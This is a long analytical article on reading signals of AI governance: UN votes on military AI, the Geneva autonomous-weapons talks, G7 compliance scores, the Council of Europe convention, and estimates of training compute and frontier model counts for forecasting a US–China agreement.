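Adoption without a vote shows only that no government asked for one. The United States let the terms of the scientific panel pass this way in August 2025. Six months later it voted against appointing the panel's members, and its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", the Associated Press reported. Only Paraguay also voted against, but 72 states took no part in the vote. China's draft of July 2024 had about 140 co-sponsors, a figure Vedomosti gives as the number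 of countries that supported it. The United States was one of the co-sponsors, and China had co-sponsored the American draft that March.

### How votes become a position on a scale

An *ideal point* is a state's position on a scale, estimated from how it votes. The political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published the best-known method for UN votes in 2017. In their model, a state's opposition to a resolution in a given year is:

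*Z = βθ + ε*

Here θ is the state's ideal point, β is how strongly the resolution divides states along the scale, and ε is random noise with a standard normal distribution. Each resolution has two thresholds, γ₁ and γ₂. A state votes yes if *Z* is below γ₁, abstains if *Z* is between the two, and votes no if *Z* is above γ₂. The probabilities are therefore:

*P(yes) = Φ(γ₁ − βθ)*

*P(abstain) = Φ(γ₂ − βθ) − Φ(γ₁ − βθ)*

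*P(no) = 1 − Φ(γ₂ − βθ)*

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose a resolution has β = 1, γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 1.5. Three imaginary states would vote as follows:

| Ideal point | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 2 | 7% | 24% | 69% |

In practice, researchers know only the votes, so they use a computer to find the ideal points, βs and thresholds that best fit the whole record. Suppose the thresholds above are known and a state votes no. A state at 2 is over 100 times as likely to vote no as a state at −1, but only 2.2 times as likely as a state at 1. One vote can therefore distinguish states far apart on the scale, but it hardly separates neighbours. After five no votes on similar resolutions, the ratio of 2.2 would grow to more than 50, if the noise in each vote is independent.

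Comparing different years is harder because the resolutions change. A state might vote "no" more often because its views have shifted or because sponsors have written harsher texts. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten identify resolutions that return with the same content and hold β and the thresholds fixed for them across years. In their model, a change in a state's vote on such a resolution is evidence that its views have shifted.

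### Why the AI votes cannot support a scale of their own

The table has only six recorded votes, and most are very one-sided. Over 90% of the states recorded as voting or abstaining supported the December 2025 texts on military AI and autonomous weapons, and over 90% also supported the panel's members. Such votes identify a few opponents but cannot be used to rank the more than 100 supporters.

Placing states on a single line also cannot explain all the votes. If the uncertain entries in the table are right, France voted differently from the United States and Russia on military AI, the United States voted differently from the other two on the scientific panel, and Russia did so on its own draft. On a line, one of the three states must be in the middle, and no single cut can separate it from both of the others, so the model has to treat one of these votes as noise.

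Researchers normally make up for the shortage of data by combining votes on all subjects. In 2025 the First Committee held recorded votes on 49 drafts, including the three on AI. A scale based on all 49 is more stable, but it mostly reflects states' views on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and weapons in space.

Kusari, Roy and Sengupta (2026), in *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering*, give examples of how a single scale can mislead. They sorted countries into three groups using their votes from 1990 to 2000 and their income per person, then compared the groups with the ideal points, which broadly show where a country stands in relation to the US-led order. Kuwait and Qatar were near the anti-American end because they voted much like China, although their security ties with the United States were growing. Mexico stayed on the anti-American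 side even after it joined a free trade agreement with the United States in 1994.

The study is less useful as another measure of states' positions on AI. None of the votes concerned AI, and the groups were based partly on income, so rich Gulf states would tend to be placed near the United States regardless of their diplomacy. Libya was placed in the middle group because of its oil income. North Korea often shared a group with South Korea because its income data were missing and the researchers substituted a regional average. Their method also treats a no, an abstention and an absence alike, which would hide the difference between the United States and China on autonomous weapons.

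Even a good scale of UN votes would measure positions in multilateral forums rather than relations between two countries, a limit of voting similarity that Fan (2026) points out in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*. The United States and China, for example, were on opposite sides over the scientific panel in February 2026, but three months later their presidents agreed to start an AI dialogue.

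### What a no vote can mean

A government may vote against a resolution on AI because it objects to the UN as the forum. The United States voted against the military AI resolution in the First Committee in 2025. In its *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation said that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. But it also wrote that "we welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN".

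The resolution was modest, calling on states to share their views at informal meetings in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), so the change probably reflects the new administration's view of the UN more than anything in the text. The delegation's explanation of its vote is strong evidence against a UN-run treaty while that administration is in office, but much weaker evidence against a deal with Beijing, which would be the kind of engagement outside the UN that the delegation said it welcomed.

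The United States and China again took opposing positions when the Security Council debated AI in September 2026. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the American representative rejected global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said some major powers were trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. Yet in the same month the two countries' presidents agreed to establish a dialogue and an incident channel. Someone following only the debate would have underestimated the chance of that agreement.

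The United States also votes against resolutions on many subjects, so each of its no votes is less informative. In November 2026 it objected to a Second Committee text on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings hosted in Tehran. The committee approved the text by 179 votes to three.

A state can also vote against a resolution because of its wording. In the December 2025 resolution on nuclear command, the Assembly "demands" human control over "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although in 2022 they had promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Their votes are therefore poor evidence that they want to let machines make those decisions. They may have objected to the Assembly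 making a demand, or to a demand that covered whole communications systems and applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

Votes on individual paragraphs can help show which part of a resolution a state objects to. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists these votes for both military texts. In the full Assembly, six states opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons as a whole and five opposed its third operative paragraph, but none opposed the first, which passed by 147 to 0 with 10 abstentions. Forecasters who want to know what the opponents might accept should start with the paragraphs that nobody voted against.

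### Texts written to please or to divide

Sponsors strongly influence the result by choosing the subject and wording. The American and Chinese drafts of 2024 dealt with the benefits of civilian AI and help for poorer countries. Almost any government could support those aims without changing its own policy, so the absence of opposition is weak evidence of support for limits on AI.

Russia's draft in November 2026 had the opposite result, although it also avoided military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said Western governments were using tricks to delay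 important decisions.

The opponents gave other reasons. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed it properly. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the United States argued that the draft favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because no money was guaranteed for poorer countries to take part in the next UN dialogue on AI. A forecaster cannot tell from these statements how the governments would vote on a limit to training compute. Counting the 79 supporters as a bloc in favour of AI regulation would also mean including Russia, which had voted against both 2025 resolutions on the military use of AI.

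### New York and Geneva

The strongest test of the voting record came in November 2026, at a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, whereas a government that votes no in the General Assembly can be outvoted.

The signs before the conference were encouraging. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The number of states ready to negotiate from the Geneva text rose from 42 to more than 70 in a year (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). In October, 163 states in New York voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, and only the United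 States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. On 16 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged the conference to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the parties agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed any commitment to one.

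People at the talks disagreed about the value of this outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favourably. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that she also regretted the conference's inability to review how states were carrying out the existing convention. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

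The five votes against were a better guide to the outcome in Geneva than the 163 in favour. Three of the five opponents went on to resist binding rules there, while the votes in favour alone would have suggested a mandate to negotiate such rules. The same three governments could have blocked any mandate but accepted a weak one, so a no vote in New York was a good sign that a government would resist binding rules, but not that it would refuse further talks.

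Consensus is difficult even when almost everyone agrees. If each of the 128 parties had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real objections are not independent or equally likely. A few military powers account for most of the risk of an objection, so their positions matter far more than the total number of states in favor.

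Large majorities would matter more if supporters left the forum that requires consensus and negotiated elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did in 1996. With about 100 states in favour, supporters could probably conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons among themselves, though again without the main military powers.

### Which changes in voting would be informative

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and changes in the vote total are mostly noise. The early counts come from Human Rights Watch (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

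| First Committee vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes, as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Unconfirmed | – |

Changes in the number of votes in favour can overstate changes in support. The number fell by five in 2025 and rose by seven in 2026, but eight fewer states took part in 2025 than in 2024, and the share in favour barely moved. Comparing a committee count with a full Assembly count is also misleading, because support for the 2025 text rose from 156 to 164 between the two votes.

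The totals were stable, but the votes of two nuclear powers changed. India voted no in the full Assembly in December 2023 but was not among the opponents or abstainers in December 2025. The United States was not among the opponents or abstainers in 2023, but by 2025 it was voting no. The American change matters much more than a few extra votes from states without advanced AI programmes, because the United States can block a consensus and has some of the leading developers.

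A change in a nuclear power's vote is most informative when the resolution's text has stayed the same. Sponsors can win a government's support by removing language it disliked, so a forecaster should compare the wording and the votes on individual paragraphs before giving the change much weight. It also helps to know whether the government has changed, because a reversal after an election may only confirm what the new leaders had already said.

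As an invented example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a binding agreement between the United States and China at 15%. She thinks the United States has a 15% chance of returning to yes on an unchanged military AI resolution next year if an agreement is coming, and a 5% chance if none is. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a yes vote would raise her estimate of an agreement from 15% to about 35%. Another no vote would lower it only to about 14%, because she expected a no in either case.

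A forecaster might learn as much from a change in the American explanation of vote as from a change in the vote itself. If the delegation stopped objecting to the UN's involvement and instead criticised a particular paragraph, negotiators would have a specific objection to address, even if the United States still voted no. A split among the United States, Britain and France on nuclear command would be a better sign than a larger majority, particularly if one of them switched to yes when the text had not changed.

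The clearest sign would be the United States and Russia dropping their objection to the words "legally binding" in the Geneva mandate before 2028, because the forum works by consensus and either country could block the wording. Even that would mainly be evidence about weapons, since a government might accept rules on what its armed forces can use while refusing any limit on how its companies train AI.

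## Comparing what states promise with what they do

Voting for a UN resolution commits a government to very little, and signing a summit declaration often commits it to little more. To find out whether governments keep their promises, a forecaster has to check whether each promise changed national law, budgets, or what companies and armies do. Several groups try to do this for AI, and their results depend heavily on which of these changes they count.

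### From a pledge to changed behaviour

A *pledge* is a government's public statement of intent, such as a summit declaration or a signature on a treaty it has not yet ratified. A *legal act*, such as ratifying the treaty or passing a statute, creates a legal duty or power. A *working institution* has staff, money and authority and is operating, such as an office that receives incident reports. *Changed behaviour* means that a developer, ministry or army does something it would not otherwise have done, such as holding back a model until it passes a test.

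These stages do not always come in order. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it has no statutory mandate and depends on companies to submit them. A legal act can also leave developers free to refuse. An American executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release, but only from companies that agree.

A tracker that counts only pledges overstates progress because many pledges lead to no further action. In July 2026, for example, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. Such a tracker could have recorded 29 new commitments, although officials were still setting up the organisation and the choice of Shanghai for its headquarters was tentative. The count also rarely falls, because governments that lose interest seldom withdraw their signatures.

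### One treaty and one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June. Only one of them, the EU, had ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

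The convention is therefore not in force. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that at least three of the five ratifications it needs must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification would not count toward those three. The convention will enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the fifth ratification. If the fifth arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

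Even then, the convention would do little to restrict frontier developers, because parties can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU, which has ratified the convention, will rely mainly on its existing AI Act.

About ten weeks later it postponed that law's duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months, although transparency rules took effect on schedule in August, as Tanner and colleagues note. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for a second group of systems, 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review. The delay did not breach the convention, which is not in force, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models are separate. But a tracker that recorded the AI Act as law in 2024 and was never updated would now list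 duties that nobody has to meet yet.

### Who signs the summit declarations

Every summit in the AI series that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 has produced a declaration. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first. China did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) reports that in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain rejected a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that 62 countries, the EU and the African Union accepted. The United States reportedly joined the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, which drew more than 80 endorsements.

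The New Delhi text has more endorsements than the Bletchley text, but this is poor evidence of growing support for limits because the subject changed. The Bletchley text warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, while the New Delhi text was mostly about access and economic benefits.

Support for a declaration can also shrink. At the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the more than 80 states present endorsed the non-binding text, and the United States and China did not. About 60 states had endorsed the text at the previous summit in 2024. The governments that stayed out in A Coruña apparently thought that even a non-binding promise could have drawbacks for them, so their refusals are more informative than most of the signatures.

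In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The A Coruña text also had 35 supporters, so a dashboard that counts signatures would show the two as equal progress.

Developers that follow the voluntary code of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process can publish answers to an OECD questionnaire about how they manage risks, and about 20 organisations did so in the first round in 2025. These reports are closer to evidence of changed behaviour than a declaration is, but they are self-reported and the OECD does not verify them. The reporting framework was revised in May 2026, yet G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts they adopted at Évian a month later.

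### Scoring promises from −1 to +1

Researchers based at the University of Toronto have scored the G7's promises since 1996 and the G20's since 2008. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) describes the method:

1. Analysts divide the summit's documents into separate commitments. Each must be precise, concern future action and bind the members politically, so "we pledge" counts and "we welcome" does not.
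2. They choose a sample, because there are too many commitments to check.
3. They search public sources for what each member did before the next summit.
4. They give each member +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. A member also gets −1 if a thorough search finds no evidence either way.
5. They average the members' scores. To turn the average into a percentage, they add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100.

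At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the EU +1 for this promise, and Japan and the United States 0. The average score is 6 / 8, or +0.75. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives 0.875, which the report rounds to 88%.

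That percentage is easy to misread because it includes credit for members that have only started work. Only six of the eight members, or 75%, received full marks. The group would have scored 50% if every member had started work but none had kept the promise. The researchers assessed 20 of the 148 commitments made at Kananaskis, and the average score was +0.61, or 80%.

A score of +1 can also stand for very different actions. The manual ranks actions by depth, from mentioning a commitment in a speech, through assigning money and staff, to passing laws and enforcing them. The action needed to earn a +1 depends on the commitment. If leaders promise to attend a meeting, for example, attending it is enough.

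The G7 scores do not cover China, but the G20 scores do, on the same scale (*Raising compliance with G20 commitments*). In an example from the manual, two months after an emergency summit in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, China had scored +0.45 and the United States +0.18. These scores cover a short period in an emergency, so they are weak evidence of how either country would treat a promise on AI.

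Kirton, who heads the scoring work, reports that G7 members' compliance with AI commitments averaged 92%, against 78% for all subjects. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the 92% average covers four of the 57 AI commitments that leaders made between 2018 and 2024. One of the four was about retraining workers, another about sharing research, and a third about rallying partners before a conference in Paris. *G7 France*, a publication for the Évian summit, gives an average of 74% for 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum computing.

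The average also leaves out changes in what leaders promise. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments made in 2018 dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the leaders' AI statement of 2025. Members could keep all their promises in both years and still do much less about risk in 2025.

### Promises to do what was already planned

In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised the main objection to compliance scores, which is that governments may keep most of their agreements because they mostly agree to what they would have done anyway. If so, a high compliance rate is weak evidence of how they would treat an agreement that required a real sacrifice.

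The promise to small firms illustrates this objection. Members promised to "sustain" their spending, and *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes members sharing "existing and planned" investments that match the leaders' commitments. Suppose that five (an invented figure) of the six members with full marks already had such programmes and would have kept them anyway. The promise could then explain the conduct of at most one member, but the score would still be 88%.

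The scoring rules do not remove this problem. The manual requires "new or altered effort" for compliance, but it does not require strict causality, so a government that fulfils a promise by chance could still count as complying. This is reasonable for recording whether governments kept their word, but less suitable for estimating how much a promise changes what they do.

Other scores from Kananaskis fit the same pattern. Every member received +1 for promoting investment in quantum technology, which most governments want to do anyway. The lowest average, −0.38, was for a promise to develop a joint roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum standards, and no member received full marks for it. This is only one of 20 commitments, but it required governments to produce something new together, as an AI treaty would.

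Researchers have tried to separate a treaty's effect from the choice to join it. One well-studied case is a clause in the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which members accept a duty not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted the duty were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these states had differed from the others beforehand, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that were similar before some of them accepted the duty, and still found an effect. The answer depends on how researchers correct for earlier differences between states, even with decades of data, and AI agreements have no comparable record.

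A forecaster can roughly correct for promises that only continue existing policy by writing down what each government was doing before it made the promise. A promise that reverses an earlier policy deserves much more weight than one that continues it.

### Rules in twenty middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines legal texts rather than summit promises. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

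A document counted only if it dealt specifically with general-purpose AI. It could qualify by defining such AI, or a recognised type such as generative AI, as what it governs, but merely using the term was not enough. A document without a definition could still qualify if it addressed people losing control of AI, or AI helping someone to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A more general law could also qualify if it named a harm such as AI voice cloning and explicitly extended its rules to AI-generated material.

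The Council of Europe convention failed this test because it covers AI in general and mentions neither of the two dangers. So the eight jurisdictions in the sample that negotiated or signed it took on no duty aimed at general-purpose AI.

The researchers found 101 documents that qualified and sorted their provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya had provisions in all four areas, but none in binding law.

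The gap between promises and practice is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six were binding, and 90 included self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. Schwab and colleagues first write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but later count a Korean law as imposing one. Their paper is a working draft, so a forecaster should check the Korean statute before relying on either claim.

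The sample also leaves out the United States, China and all military rules, and the researchers recorded what documents require, not whether anyone obeys. Legal force may be a poor guide to obedience in some countries. A Japanese expert told them that recipients of ministry guidance take it to mean "obey". A Canadian expert said that Canada's voluntary code had little influence because major frontier developers had not signed it. A count of binding rules would not show this difference between the Japanese guidance and the Canadian code.

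### What the dashboards record

| Tracker | What it counts | Updates | Who supplies or checks the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Policy Navigator | Policies and their status, in 89 state profiles | Rolling | National officials supply much of the content |
| Stanford AI Index | AI-related bills passed in G20 states | Yearly | Stanford researchers |
| Schwab and colleagues | Provisions, their legal force and confirmed absences | Snapshot from 30 July 2026, with revisions | Outside experts reviewed each jurisdiction |
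| G7 compliance reports | Members' actions on a sample of promises | Interim and final report for each summit | Volunteer analysts, who invite corrections |
| Overheid.nl | Signatures, ratifications and entry into force | As states act | The Dutch government |

The G7 reports are the only source that regularly tracks what governments do after making a promise, and they seldom cover what AI developers do. The Stanford count covers only 11 of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. National officials who supply entries about their own country have a reason to list every strategy but little reason to report when one has lapsed.

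Comparing promises with actions is easier when trackers record searches that found nothing. Schwab and colleagues reported finding no qualifying document in South Africa, where the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. On most trackers, a blank entry could mean either that researchers found nothing or that nobody looked.

### Would a treaty be as empty as the pledges?

A sceptic can argue that governments that ignore their pledges would also ignore a treaty. The EU's postponement is good evidence for this, because the AI Act is binding and carries fines for violations, yet European governments still delayed some of its duties when these became inconvenient.

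Supporters of a treaty can reply that pledges fail because they aren't binding. Twenty states have signed the Council of Europe's convention but none has ratified it, and supporters can argue that governments are holding back because they take binding duties more seriously than declarations. This argument is weaker than it looks, because ratification is slow even when a government wants it. The EU took 20 months to ratify after signing.

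The EU's delay is also limited evidence about treaties, because the EU was changing its own law and no rival government had made concessions in return for the original dates. Under an agreement to limit AI training, Beijing could postpone its duties if Washington postponed its own. That threat might keep both governments in compliance, provided each could see what the other was doing. Without inspections, a binding treaty would give them little more assurance than a declaration.

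The gap between promises and conduct should therefore have little effect on a forecast of a treaty. It is better evidence of what a treaty would need to work. None of these trackers compares developers under a binding duty with developers under the same duty in voluntary form, which would be a fairer test of whether binding rules matter.

### The earliest useful stage

Pledges come first, but they are common whether or not an agreement is coming. Changed behaviour is the most convincing evidence, but it usually comes late and is hard to attribute to a promise. New institutions can appear early, but Schwab and colleagues found that many governments build the capacity to test models before they make testing mandatory. A new safety institute is therefore weak evidence that binding rules will follow.

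The earliest useful signal is usually a legal act that imposes an unwanted duty. For a US–China agreement, a good example would be both countries requiring large developers to report serious AI incidents to the government. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028 if an agreement is coming and a 20% chance if none is (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so seeing both laws would raise the estimated probability of an agreement from 15% to 31%, compared with 22% after the summit declaration in the earlier example.

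A bill should not count as a legal act. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that impose duties on AI providers, but none of these bills had passed by the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues they expected Chile's bill to go no further in its present form. A forecaster should also record the date when a duty starts to apply, and lower her estimate again if the government postpones it.

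A parliamentary vote can be an early sign that a government will ratify a treaty it has signed. The European Parliament approved the Council of Europe's convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and the EU later ratified it. In the United States, the first public step toward ratification would probably be a hearing in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

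## Counting large training runs and the actors able to carry them out

Projects that track promises seldom cover what AI developers do. Large training runs are easier to track because they need thousands of chips and enough electricity to run them. Counting these runs could help forecasters if an agreement is easier to reach and check when few actors could break it, and if large training runs reveal who those actors are. The number of large runs, and of organisations with enough chips for one, would then indicate how workable a treaty is. A workable treaty can still be unlikely, so these counts could only be part of a forecast.

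### Why small groups might cooperate more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made the classic case that small groups are more likely than large ones to secure a shared benefit. If three landowners share the benefit of a cleaner river equally, one of them may gain enough to pay for the whole clean-up. With 1,000 landowners, no one would gain enough to do that, and nobody would notice if one failed to contribute.

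In the 1990s, Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, asked when a treaty can survive without a world government to enforce it. He called a treaty *self-enforcing* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In a simple version of his model, a state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. A group of *k* members will restrain themselves only if *kb* is at least *c*, and the stable treaty has the smallest *k* that meets this condition.

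Suppose there are ten states, *b* is 4 and *c* is 10 (invented figures). A treaty with three members gives each of them 12 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other two would get only 8 each at a cost of 10, so they would stop too, and the state that left would lose its gain. A fourth state would stay out, because it gets 12 as an outsider without bearing any cost and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 as a member. The three-member treaty is therefore stable, but each state would get 40 − 10 = 30 if all ten joined. The model thus supports small treaties mainly where a few states cause most of the problem.

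Both theories are about people who benefit from something without contributing to it. A state that keeps training AI while others stop might also gain power over them, which is a stronger reason to stay out. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were the smallest possible group, yet they took 17 years to reach their first agreement on nuclear dangers. Having few actors makes a treaty easier to verify but does much less to make rivals want one.

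It also matters whether the actors counted are companies or governments, because five American developers would each need to be inspected, but the United States would join a treaty as a single party.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

When the hardware is known, the calculation is:

*training compute = number of chips × seconds of running time × peak speed × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, at a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days at 30% utilisation, the total is:

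*100,000 × 7,776,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

An outsider has to guess several of these values. If the developer trained with 16-bit numbers, for example, the peak speed and the total would both halve. Utilisation is uncertain even for developers. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the EU's version of this formula to the family's largest model. Using utilisation measured on a smaller model gave a compute estimate 2.2 times as high as assuming 30% throughout.

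The same formula gives the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given total in 90 days. The costs are based on $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, in line with the figures for the large cluster.

| Training compute | H100s needed | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 220 | $7–11 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,200 | $65–110 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 22,000 | $0.65–1.1 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 220,000 | $6.5–11 billion |

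A second method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of text), so compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

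Many companies no longer publish the numbers that either method needs. In those cases, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

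### Who has trained the largest models

Epoch AI's detailed list from mid-2025 has 33 models that Epoch believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The list gives high-precision estimates for only nine of them and no numerical estimate for eight. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models, so the true count might have been as high as 55.

Twelve developers produced the 33 models. Seven American developers made 26 of them, three Chinese developers made four, the French company Mistral made two, and Saudi Arabia's Aramco made one. OpenAI alone made eight, so the number of models is a poor guide to the number of actors.

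Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a probable range from Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so Grok-3 may have been the only model above 10²⁶. Every model with an estimate within a factor of ten of Grok-3's came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. All five are US companies, so by that measure only the United States had frontier developers in mid-2025.

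A list of large training runs can miss capable actors. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP needed to be on the list, yet it was among the best openly available models of its time. Anyone who planned a treaty from the list alone would have overlooked one of China's leading developers.

Newer totals are even less certain. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either growth slowed or companies trained larger models without publishing enough for outsiders to measure them. Outsiders cannot tell which from the count of known runs.

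### Forecasts of how many models will pass the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above several training compute thresholds. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allotted 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts and 90% intervals for the running total.

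| Training compute above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 fits the first row, since the model's figure for the end of 2024 was 23. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They expect their medians to be too low because their source omits less prominent models.

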